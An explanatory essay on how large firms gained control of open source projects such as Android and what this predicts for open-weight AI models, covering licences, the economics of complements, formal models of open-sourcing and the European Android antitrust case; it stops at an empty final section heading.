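# Corporate capture of open source software and what it predicts for open-weight AI models

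## What "open" grants, and what capture means

Open source software is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute the source code for any purpose. Volunteers wrote much of the early code, but companies now pay for a large part of the development because their own products run on the software. The nearest equivalent in artificial intelligence is the open-weight model. A company trains a model, then publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download. In both cases the public gets something valuable for free, but the company that paid for the work may keep powers that people who download a copy don't get.

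"Corporate capture" of open source software means that large firms gain lasting control over a project, or most of the income from it, even though anyone is free to copy the code. This happened with Android, Chromium, Kubernetes and several databases. Whether open-weight models are heading the same way depends first on what a release grants.

### Source code, licences and forks

Programmers write software as source code, text that other programmers can read. For many languages, a compiler then translates this text into instructions a computer can run. Anyone with the source code can fix a bug, add a feature and rebuild the program, usually within hours on an ordinary computer. Someone with only the compiled instructions can run the program but do little else with it.

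Copyright forbids copying by default, so code needs a licence to be open. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost anything, including use inside a closed product, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Copyleft licences, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms. This condition applies only to distribution, so a company that runs changed GPL code on its own servers and sells access over the internet does not have to share its changes. A stricter variant, the Affero GPL, was written to close that gap. Source-available licences let people read the code but forbid some uses, most often selling it as a service in competition with the sponsor, the firm that pays for most of the development. They are not open source licences, which must allow use for any purpose.

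Some open-weight models use the same licences as open source software. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who builds such models, lists DeepSeek's models under MIT and Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Other models carry custom conditions that make them source-available. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Meta's Muse Spark Open both require a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue. The terms of earlier Gemma models let Google restrict use remotely. Lambert's list includes no copyleft licences, and courts have not yet tested many of the custom terms.

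A fork is an independent continuation of a project from a copy of its code. It is the standard answer to worries about control, because if the sponsor misbehaves, others can take the code and leave. An open source licence makes this legal for every version already published, even if the sponsor later relicenses the project, which means releasing new versions under different and usually stricter terms. But a fork is easier to start than to sustain, because no licence supplies the trademark, the programmers to maintain the copy, or the users, who have to move as well.

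### Why weights are not source code

A language model is a very long calculation whose results depend on its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each part of the calculation bears on the next. Training finds those numbers. It starts from random values, feeds in some text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. One step looks like this:

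w_new = w_old − η × ∇L(w_old)

w stands for all the weights, L for the error on the current batch of text, ∇L for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η for a small step size. Developers repeat this update over trillions of fragments, then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers. Running the model does not change the weights. The software takes the prompt, calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

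The formula also shows that a training step needs the current weights and some text, but not the text that produced those weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can therefore continue training them on their own data, which produces a derivative model. Moonshot did this on a large scale with its own release. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July.

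Training Kimi K3 from scratch requires the original text, the rules for filtering it, the code and settings of the training run, and the computing power to repeat it. None of this is in the weights file. In that respect, weights are closer to compiled instructions than to source code, although they are much easier to alter than a compiled program. This makes a fork weaker for a model than for a program. People who fork a program start from the same place as its sponsor, but a model fork gives them only one finished generation, without the means to train the next from scratch.

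Even running an open-weight model can be hard. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each they fill about 5.6 terabytes, and even compressed to half a byte each they fill 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a consumer graphics card (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The right to run the model is therefore worth most to people who have a rack of servers.

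The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the established definition of open source software, has tried to write these missing pieces into a definition of open source AI. Version 1.0, released in October 2024, keeps the familiar freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and adds that exercising them requires access to "the preferred form to make modifications". For a machine-learning system, that means the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data itself, as the legal reading in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) points out, so a developer may describe text that it has no right to pass on.

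Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires. The finding covers only prominent releases, and fully open models do exist. Lambert names several families released with their data and code, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss national model that a public consortium released in full. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between, with much but not all of its data public.

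People disagree about how much the missing recipe matters. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, describes the charge of "open washing", in which firms gain goodwill for openness while withholding much of its substance. Foster also argues that a partial release still cuts costs and spreads skills to firms outside the leading group. Both points can hold, because the weights give a company most of what it needs to run a model cheaply next month, but not most of what it needs to be sure of a good model in five years.

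### Access rights and control rights

Yue and Nagle (2025) distinguish access rights from control rights in *Igniting Innovation*, a study of the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Access rights allow people to use, copy and change released code. Control rights are the power to decide what happens to the project next, which may come from formal rules or from the informal authority of whoever has written most of the code. One firm can therefore hold all the control rights to a project that anyone is free to copy.

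People with a free copy of the software still care who steers the next version because they have usually invested in the software. A chip maker, for example, may spend years fitting its hardware to one framework, and that work is useless anywhere else. Whoever controls the framework can then change it to suit a rival chip, or ask for something in return for leaving it alone. Exploiting someone's sunk investment in this way is called hold-up. The theory that Yue and Nagle use predicts that the threat grows as the exposed party's alternatives get worse, and that firms that see it coming invest less.

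Kimi K3 illustrates both kinds of right. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex.ai, 2026) listed 26 providers selling access to it in October 2026, so its access rights clearly have practical effect. But Moonshot alone decided how to release its successor. It began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days only Moonshot had its best model.

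Four older cases, the last of them a group of three databases, show where the same split can lead.

- Google released the Android phone operating system in 2008, mostly under the Apache licence, and phone makers around the world adopted it. The app store and many of the services that apps rely on stayed outside the open code, in closed Google software that makers get only by contract.
- Chromium, another Google project of 2008, is the open browser code beneath Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Opera and Brave. Google employs most of the people who write it, and so largely settles what the next version of all these browsers will do.
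- Kubernetes, which Google opened in 2014 and handed to a foundation a year later, starts, stops and repairs programs across large groups of machines. No company owns it, yet much of the income goes to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell it as a managed service on their clouds.
- The companies behind the databases MongoDB, Elasticsearch and Redis gave their code away, and cloud firms sold hosted versions. Between 2018 and 2024 all three companies moved new versions to source-available licences, and in two of the cases rivals and users answered with forks.

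### Three tests of capture

It would be easy to call all of this capture, and then the word would cover any company that makes money near an open project. A narrower meaning is more useful. A firm has captured an open project when three things are true together:

1. Others depend on the project.
2. The firm holds control rights, or a bottleneck, that they cannot cheaply avoid.
3. The firm uses that position for its own advantage.

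Android meets the definition of capture because phone makers outside China have built their businesses on it, and Google owns the app store their customers expect. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had licensed the store only to makers who also installed its search app and browser, and the EU's General Court largely upheld that finding in 2022.

Blender, the open program for 3D animation, shows that a company can fund a project out of self-interest without capturing it. In 2019 Epic Games granted the Blender Foundation $1.2 million over three years. Epic stood to benefit because it sells a game engine, which is worth more when artists have good free tools for making game content. Blender meets the first test for capture, since many studios depend on it. But it is not captured, because the foundation continued to decide how Blender would develop and Epic gained no control over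 studios' access to it.

Most disagreements will be about the second test, since "cheaply" is a matter of degree. The practical way to judge it is to estimate what it would cost to fork the project or move to something else. The third test is awkward because a sponsor that holds a bottleneck and behaves well fails it today but could pass it next year, with no change to the code or the licence.

Dependence on open-weight models, the first test, is growing fast. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from the developer platform Vercel, which saw these models' share of its observed traffic rise from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers are only part of the market. The traffic is also spread over several makers, so it does not yet amount to dependence on any one of them.

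### The layers of an AI system

The bottleneck can lie outside the model. Foster treats AI as a value chain, a series of stages at which different firms add value and take a share of it. A user's request to a model depends on quite a few of these stages.

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the arithmetic | Nvidia's processors, Amazon's Trainium |
| Data centres and clouds | House, power and rent out the chips | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure |
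| Training data | Supplies the text and tasks that shape the weights | Common Crawl |
| Frameworks | Turn a model's design into instructions for chips | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
| Models | Produce the answers | Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek |
| Registries | Store weights for download | Hugging Face |
| Hosting | Runs models and sells access | Amazon Bedrock |
| Routers | Pass each request to one of many models or hosts | OpenRouter |
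| Developer tools | Connect models to code, files and other programs | Kiro |
| Applications | Serve the end user | Chatbots, coding assistants |

Openness at one layer does not guarantee openness at the others. Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, remarking that customers say open weights put them "in control of their AI". That is fair as far as access goes, since anyone can download Ergo and run it elsewhere. But Amazon also makes the Trainium chips, runs Bedrock and sells Kiro, and the fastest version of Ergo is available only on Amazon's hardware. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that this version runs at 2,200 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with over 400 for the ordinary Bedrock service. Companies that operate between model and user have also been bought. Gillin reports that Stripe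 bought OpenRouter in August 2026 for $7.5 billion and that Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

Users are also more exposed when the open alternative is worse. A customer of a closed model can switch if open-weight models are as good, but the right to download them gives that customer little bargaining power if they are much worse.

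*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the delay. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These numbers grow by one each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was 64 when its weights came out. They also exclude unreleased closed models.

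Others have also found a delay of roughly three months on general tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average delay for early 2026 at four months on its own index. The delay is longer for specialized skills. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a delay of six to seven months in computer security.

The measured capability gap between open and closed models depends heavily on whether the test's questions and answers are public. On 23 October, by the figures Willison quotes, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and the closed leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index that gave 60% of the weight to private questions or withheld answers. Opus stayed at 58 and Kimi fell to 46, though neither model had changed. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November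 and scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That would make the gap about 19 points if a minor revision of the index in the meantime did not change Kimi's score.

One explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to public tests. Another is that the new index has harder questions, which spread the scores out. Probably both are true, but there is other evidence for the first. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put the delay at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Amazon's launch figures show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of Opus at 71.3. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it kept out of training, Opus scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon set and ran that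 second test, so Ergo's lead over Kimi deserves some suspicion. Opus's lead of about 20 points over Ergo is more credible, because it is unflattering to Amazon.

Open models have a price advantage, but it is less consistent than their reputation suggests. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is half the price of Opus 5.5, by Willison's calculation, and a quarter of the price of Fable 5.2. ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Ergo even lower, at $1 for input and $3 for output on Bedrock and slightly less elsewhere. But OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol has the same list price as Kimi and scores 55 to Kimi's 46 on the new Artificial Analysis index. A buyer who cares only about quality for the price may well do better with a closed model.

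Open weights let customers buy access to a model from a seller its maker did not choose, which a closed model does not allow. Nine providers were selling Ergo within two days of its release. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. DeepSeek's customers could look for another company running the same weights.

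## Why firms give away software and models

A company that publishes its weights lets other sellers undercut it with its own model, so it can't count on earning back the cost of training by selling access. Several companies publish anyway, and most expect the release to raise their income from something else that people buy along with a model.

### The economics of complements

A complement is a product that is worth more when another product is cheap or plentiful. Chips are a complement of AI models because running a model takes computing power. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the basic theory in 1838 for copper and zinc, which brass makers have to buy together.

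Suppose buyers need a model and computing time to run it, and neither is any use without the other. One company sells the model at a price p1, another sells computing time at a price p2, and neither has any costs. Buyers take fewer units as the price of the pair rises:

Q = 100 − p1 − p2

The model maker earns p1 × (100 − p1 − p2), which for any given p2 is largest when p1 = (100 − p2)/2. By the same reasoning, the computing company sets p2 = (100 − p1)/2. Both conditions hold only if each company charges 33.3. The pair then costs 66.7, buyers take 33.3 units, and each company earns 1,111.

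If the model becomes free, demand is 100 − p2. The computing company's best price is then 50, at which it sells 50 units and earns 2,500 per period instead of 1,111. It would therefore pay up to the difference, 1,389 per period, to make the model free. One way to do that is to train a competing model and publish the weights.

Buyers also gain, as their surplus rises from 556 to 1,250. Surplus is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, or Q²/2 when demand is a straight line. The model maker's income falls from 1,111 to zero.

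Giving a product away can therefore help buyers and entrench the giver at the same time. The computing company has removed the only other firm with any power over the combined price. It now earns as much as a monopolist over both products, which would also charge 50 for the two together. In Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025), Gail Slater, speaking as the US Justice Department's antitrust chief, said that being able to build on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups". This is true for start-ups that make applications, because they buy models. A start-up that hoped to sell its own model is in the same position as the model maker in the example, which lost everything.

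The computing company gains 1,389 only if it has no rivals. If many companies sold identical computing time, competition would push its price down to cost, and none of them would profit from a free model. The gain also depends on the model's earlier price. If competition had already pushed that price down to 10, the computing company would be earning 2,025, and making the model free would add only 475.

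### Teece on who profits from an innovation

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why firms that invent something often fail to profit from it. He argued that who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things needed to make and sell it, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. An inventor whose product is hard to copy can profit without owning much else, but when copying is easy and the complementary assets are scarce, most of the profit goes to the owner of those assets.

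*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) gives the example of synthetic insulin, whose formulation patents expired more than two decades ago. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

The same paper applies Teece's framework to generative AI. Patents do little to stop copying, since Google's researchers published the basic design of today's language models in 2017. Keeping weights, data and training know-how secret works better, but secrecy can fail suddenly. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced by the end of that year descended from LLaMA. Closed models still kept their customers, which suggests that customers were paying for more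 than the weights.

The paper lists six complementary assets:

- the computing power to train models
- the capacity to run them for customers
- safety procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that is not public
- the feedback that a large number of users provides

Publishing weights gives away none of these assets. It deliberately makes the model easy to copy, which by Teece's reasoning shifts the profit towards whoever owns the scarce assets. That suits a company that owns them but is risky for one that doesn't. Meta said in early 2024 that it was assembling 350,000 Nvidia processors, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Meta would still control that hardware, and therefore how the next model is trained, no matter how freely it shared the last one.

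Azoulay and colleagues expected control of these assets to leave a few large firms in charge of the models, with newcomers confined to building applications. Their best hope for openness was a "rogue" giant that published models to weaken its rivals. Their forecast now looks too pessimistic about newcomers, because the best open-weight model comes from Moonshot, a start-up. It looks more accurate on income. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cites Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about 4% of the revenue. If both figures are right, closed models bring in roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work.

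### What formal models of open-sourcing predict

In several economic models, a company has more reason to publish when it is behind. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model AI development as a race in which each team cares only about its distance from its strongest rival. Publishing brings a team bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts recruits, but it also helps everyone else. A team publishes if it gains more from doing so than its strongest rival does.

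Suppose the leader's score is 100, a follower's is 70, and publishing a model adds 5 points to the publisher's score. If the follower publishes, the leader learns enough from its model to gain only 2 points, so the gap narrows from 30 to 27. The follower has more to learn from the leader's model and would gain 9 points from it. Publishing would therefore cut the leader's lead to 26, so the leader keeps its model closed. This simplified example leaves out prices and customers, and assumes that the gains from different releases add up.

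*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models how firms weigh faster technical progress, with help from outsiders, against immediate income from selling access. In the model, small firms with few applications for the technology stay closed because they need the income. Firms that dominate the applications also stay closed, because outside contributions are trivial next to their own resources. Firms between these extremes publish the technology. Habibi's data also show that for-profit developers are 14–18% less likely than others to open an AI model.

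Habibi's prediction about the largest firms conflicts with the economics of complements, in which the firm that sells the most of the complement gains the most from a free model. Habibi assumes that firms publish to get outside help, whereas the computing company in the example wants buyers to spend less on models. Habibi's theory does not easily explain why Nvidia, which dominates AI chips, is publishing more.

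A sponsor's openness may also depend on how tied its customers already are. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, set up a model with one developer, one customer that builds a product on the developer's model, and a cheap competitor that arrives later. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but some of the published material also makes it easier to move to the competitor. Meanwhile the customer picks up know-how that works only with the model it already uses. It stays if

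k × Q1 ≥ η1

where Q1 is how much it used the model at first, k is how strongly that use lowers its later costs, and η1 is how open the developer was.

When k is small, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer opens up fully, charges a high price and lets the customer leave later. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. At a middling k, the developer keeps the high price but restricts openness (Defend). At a large k, it cuts the price and opens up again, though not completely (Dominate). Using the values from one of the paper's illustrations, openness is 1.5 when k is 0.1, 0.33 when k is 0.2, and about 1.29 when k is 0.25.

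Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are equally good, and their measure of openness includes documentation and tools as well as weights. Their results therefore don't predict whether a given firm will publish its weights, but they show that one can infer little from openness alone. A developer may be open because it has given up on keeping a customer or because it is fairly sure of keeping one.

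In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) fit a statistical model to data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, and estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. They conclude that firms release open models mainly for long-term benefits, because outside developers produce data and techniques that improve the next model. In their data, 100 more outside developers are associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

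The evidence for this long-run motive is weaker than it seems. Jamison and Yu could not observe what openness costs a firm, so they chose cost figures that fit the firms' actual choices. Any part of those choices that short-run gains don't explain must then be attributed to long-run gains. The estimated effect on the next model also rests on only 62 pairs of successive models. The findings on adoption are perhaps more useful. Openness attracted developers to weaker models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and turned negative at about 0.43 on a scale where the best model in the sample scored 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because strong models need so much hardware that few developers can run them themselves.

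### What the main sponsors sell

Google gives away Android and Chromium but sells advertising, which brought in about three-quarters of parent company Alphabet's revenue in 2024, according to its annual report. Cheap phones and fast browsers lead people to search more, which lets Google sell more advertising. Google has kept its search engine closed. It divides its AI models in much the same way, publishing the smaller Gemma models and selling access to the closed Gemini models.

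Nvidia, which sells chips, plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, which cites a securities filing and interviews that company executives gave to WIRED. The Decoder sees the plan as a response to Chinese open models and a way to keep developers on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's treatment of other companies' models supports that reading. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* mentions that Nvidia published its own compressed version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A chip seller gains from any model that people run on its chips, whereas a company competing on models would have little reason to improve a rival's.

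Anyone may run Alibaba's Qwen models elsewhere, but Alibaba also charges customers to run them on its own cloud, as Xu and colleagues note. They cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. All of these need computing power, but the count does not show how much of it Alibaba supplies.

Meta sells advertising on its social networks. It explained its early releases in 2024 by saying that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu). That was a good reason to publish while it was true, but Meta has since started selling access and has changed its release policy more than once.

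Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are in the weakest position because they sell access to the same models they publish. In the worked example, a company that owned the model and was the only seller of computing time would lose nothing by making the model free, because it would earn 2,500 however it divided the price of 50 between the two. But many other companies sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3. A little-known company can still gain overall if publishing brings in customers who would otherwise never have tried its model. Moonshot's head start with its newest version and its licence terms for larger hosting companies also protect some of its income.

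### When releases should stop or narrow

All this leads to a prediction. A sponsor that publishes for the sake of a complement should do so as long as

s × G > C + L

where G is the extra income that a free model brings to all sellers of the complement, s is the share of it that the sponsor captures, C is the cost of training and releasing the model, and L is the income the sponsor gives up by not selling the model itself. Releases should stop when G or s falls far enough, or when C or L rises far enough.

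G falls when other free models become available. In the worked example, G is 2,500 − ((100 − p)/2)², where p is the price of the best alternative model. If a comparable model is already free, G is zero. Nvidia should then gain little from training its own models, since Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek already exist. Its $26 billion probably makes more sense as insurance in case Chinese developers stop publishing their models or start tuning them for Chinese chips.

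Database companies struggled because their share of the spending generated by their free software fell once cloud firms entered the market. Among firms that release open-weight models, Nvidia probably has the most secure share, because it sells chips to many of the companies that host models. Alibaba loses some of its share to other clouds, and a start-up may lose most of its share.

L rises as models become more valuable to sell. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that some observers saw this effect in the industry's turn to secrecy, which coincided with the first economically useful models. Developers gave safety as their reason. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expected it to become "completely obvious" that open-sourcing AI is unwise. The timing fits both explanations, because a more capable model is both more dangerous to release and more profitable to keep. A better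 test would be whether companies also withhold models that are valuable but harmless.

A sponsor can narrow what it gives away before stopping altogether. It can publish later, restrict who may sell hosting, or keep the fastest version for its own machines, as Amazon does with Ergo. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, argues that open releases are already narrowing, and that without them a few labs could raise prices and take much of buyers' current surplus. In the worked example, buyers' surplus would fall from 1,250 back to 556 if the free model disappeared and the old model maker returned. The fall would be smaller if weights already released stayed good enough for most purposes.

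### Rival explanations

Firms may also publish for reasons largely unrelated to complements. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that openness could attract researchers, improve a company's reputation and give it influence over technical standards. Governments may want their country's models to spread. These motives overlap but lead to different behaviour.

| Motive | What the firm would publish | What would end it |
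|---|---|---|
| Sales of a complement | Anything that increases use of the complement, even improved versions of rivals' models | Rivals take the sales, or comparable free models make its own unnecessary |
| Recruitment | Methods and papers that give researchers credit | Hiring becomes easy |
| Reputation | Impressive releases, with weak ones held back | Harmful use of a model embarrasses the firm |
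| Standards | Tools and formats, early, before a rival's catch on | One standard wins |
| National policy | Domestic models, even at a loss | The government changes its priorities |

Ordinary software provides the best evidence against the complement explanation. Emery, Lim and Ye (2024), in *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation*, measured how US companies' share prices moved in the three days after they published a project on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Investors valued the average project at about $843,000. Emery and colleagues then had a language model rate how far each project complemented the company's commercial products. Standalone projects tended to be worth more than complementary ones, so complements were not the main source of value.

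This counts against complements as a general explanation of why firms publish code, but it is weaker evidence about the few releases that reshape a market. Investors can't tell within three days how a release will affect an industry over five years, and a rating based mostly on a project's description could easily miss the purpose of a project like Android, which looks like a product in its own right. Other results in the same study fit the worked example fairly well. Projects were worth more to firms that faced less competition, and more under copyleft licences, which make it harder for rivals to build closed products on the code.

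Recruitment and reputation explain some early AI releases better than recent ones. In 2022 Meta published a detailed log of how it trained its OPT model but kept the largest version's weights from the general public. This earned the researchers credit but gave chip makers and cloud providers little to sell. Most prominent releases now include the weights but not the full details of how the model was trained, which makes them less useful to other researchers but is enough for companies that sell computing power.

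Nvidia's 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, emphasizes the national motive, arguing that America will win by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals and farms. Nvidia probably wants American models to succeed, but a purely national motive would not explain why it has also improved a Chinese one.

Some firms also release models out of conviction. In Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest*, Eiso Kant, co-founder of the model maker Poolside, described the company's turn to open source as ideological. Nvidia is also an investor in Poolside and may be funding the same models to help sell its chips.

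The motives are hardest to separate in China, where publishing models helps both to sell cloud services and to spread Chinese technology. If Alibaba's releases stopped bringing in cloud customers and the company still published its best models, national policy or reputation would be the more likely reason.

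## Closed services and contracts on an open base: Android

Google gives Android away to bring traffic to its search engine, but the open licence lets a phone maker take the code, install a rival search engine and send Google no traffic. Google guarded against this by keeping some of what a phone needs out of the open code and attaching conditions to those parts.

### What the open code leaves out

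Android's open-source code covers the basics of an operating system, such as starting the phone, drawing the screen and running apps. Google keeps much of the rest in a closed package, Google Mobile Services. The package includes the Play Store, Chrome, Search, Maps and Google Play Services, according to *Paranoid Android* (2024), a paper from the think tank EPICENTER. Play Services runs in the background, and other apps use it to find the phone's location, send messages and take payments.

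Suppose a taxi app gets the passenger's position from Play Services and uses Google's messaging system to wake the phone and alert the passenger when the car arrives. Both functions fail on a phone with only the open code. The developer can rewrite them to use another supplier and retest the app, but that is a lot of work for what may be very few customers.

Google moved more functions into closed software as Android grew. In Controlplane Labs' *Android Was Open Until It Won*, Greg Herbster, who runs a small software company, argues that Google won phone makers over with openness and then withdrew it. Google also had a practical reason, because phone makers were slow to pass on new versions of Android, while Google can update Play Services itself, even on phones several years old.

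Whatever the motive, forks fell further behind. The gap between Google's closed programming interfaces and the open code kept widening from 2011 to 2018, the years covered by the European antitrust case. Google did not dispute this, according to *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), in which the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ended the case. Volunteers have written microG, a partial open replacement for Play Services, but it still needs Google's servers for some functions, including notifications.

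### Contracts that covered every phone

Wolters Kluwer's *AG Opinion in Google Android* explains that a device maker had to sign the first of Google's contracts for the closed package to get the second, and the second to get the third.

| Contract | What the maker received | What the maker accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-fragmentation agreement | The right to sign the next contract | To sell no device with a version of Android that Google had not approved |
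| Distribution agreement | The Play Store and other Google apps | To pre-install Google Search and, from 2012, Chrome |
| Revenue-share agreement | Part of Google's advertising revenue | Until 2014, to pre-install no rival search service on any device in an agreed range |

The payments for exclusive search were hard to compete with because they depended on a whole range of phones. Suppose a maker sells 10 million phones a year and Google pays it €2 for each, provided that none carries a rival search app. A rival wants a place on 1 million of them. If the maker agrees, it loses Google's payment on all 10 million, so the rival has to pay at least

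r = s × N / m = €2 × 10 million / 1 million = €20 per phone

where s is Google's payment per phone, N is the number of phones in the range and m is the number that the rival wants. If Google paid phone by phone, €2 would be enough. In 2014 Google did switch to agreements of that kind.

The anti-fragmentation agreement also meant that a maker trying an incompatible version of Android on just one cheap model risked losing the Play Store on every phone it sold. Most new products start small, and Google's contracts made a small start almost as costly for the maker as leaving Google altogether.

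### Amazon's Fire devices

Amazon was better placed than most companies to do without Google. It had an online shop, a stock of books and films, and the money to pay programmers. In 2011 it released the Kindle Fire, a tablet with a modified version of Android that it later named Fire OS. The licence allowed Amazon to do this without permission, but it still needed its own app store, a replacement for Google's maps, and developers willing to adapt their apps.

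That was enough for a cheap tablet, but Fire OS could become a real alternative to Google's Android only if other companies built devices for it. Six of the largest makers refused and, according to findings the CJEU recounts, told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Amazon's own Fire Phone came out in 2014 and sold badly. Amazon wrote off $170 million, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and stopped selling the phone the next year.

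In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone running Alibaba's Aliyun system. Alibaba said that Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer on Android. Google called Aliyun an incompatible version of Android, which Alibaba denied.

Google argued that Fire OS had failed for other reasons, including its lack of the Play Store. This is a reasonable explanation but a weak defence, since Google decided who got the Play Store. Later events suggest that the closed services could stop most forks even without the contracts. In 2019 American trade restrictions prevented Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open code, but its sales outside China fell sharply, though restrictions on its chip supply from 2020 also contributed. Since late 2018 Google has also let manufacturers sell incompatible phones in Europe alongside their Google ones, but no fork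 has gained a significant share of the market. The contracts probably mattered most in the early years, when the open code was more complete and Amazon was looking for partners.

### The European case

The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018, after finding that it dominated three markets. Outside China, Android had over 95% of the market for phone operating systems that makers can license, which excludes Apple's, and the Play Store accounted for over 90% of app downloads on Android. Google also had over 90% of internet search in most European countries (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2018). The Commission decided that Google had abused this position by tying Search and Chrome to the Play Store, paying for Search to be the only pre-installed search engine, and obstructing forks of Android.

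Google pointed out that its contracts did not stop people from downloading another search app. The Commission replied that few people do. In 2016 over 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, where Microsoft had pre-installed its own search engine, Bing. This suggests that pre-installation matters, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, since people who bought a Windows phone perhaps already liked Microsoft's products. The courts did not require the Commission to separate the effect of pre-installation from that of quality, and they found Google's evidence on quality insufficient.

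In September 2022 the General Court, which hears such cases first, upheld the findings on tying and on forks but annulled the one on exclusive payments. According to the CJEU's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision* (2022), the Commission had not shown that the payments covered a significant part of the search market. It had also made several errors in calculating whether a rival as efficient as Google could have afforded to match them, and it had denied Google a hearing on that calculation. Whole-range payments could shut out a rival, but the Commission had not proved that these did. The court still treated the payments as relevant background, because revenue-share agreements of both kinds had kept rival search apps off more than half of the Google Android devices sold in Europe from 2011 to 2016.

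The General Court set the fine at €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026, so the fine and the remaining findings are final (CJEU, *Google Android*, 2026).

By then the contracts had changed. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2025) describes the current ones in *Appendix C* of a decision on mobile platforms. Makers pay Google a fee for each device with its app package, and they can license Search and Chrome separately at no charge. Google then pays them to put Search and Chrome on the home screen. In 2024 these payments at least covered the licence fees of each of the five largest Android makers in the UK, which also received a share of revenue. A maker can now refuse Google's search engine, but it gives up money on every phone if it does. The authority concluded that the agreements create a barrier to any rival mobile platform.

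### The fragmentation defence

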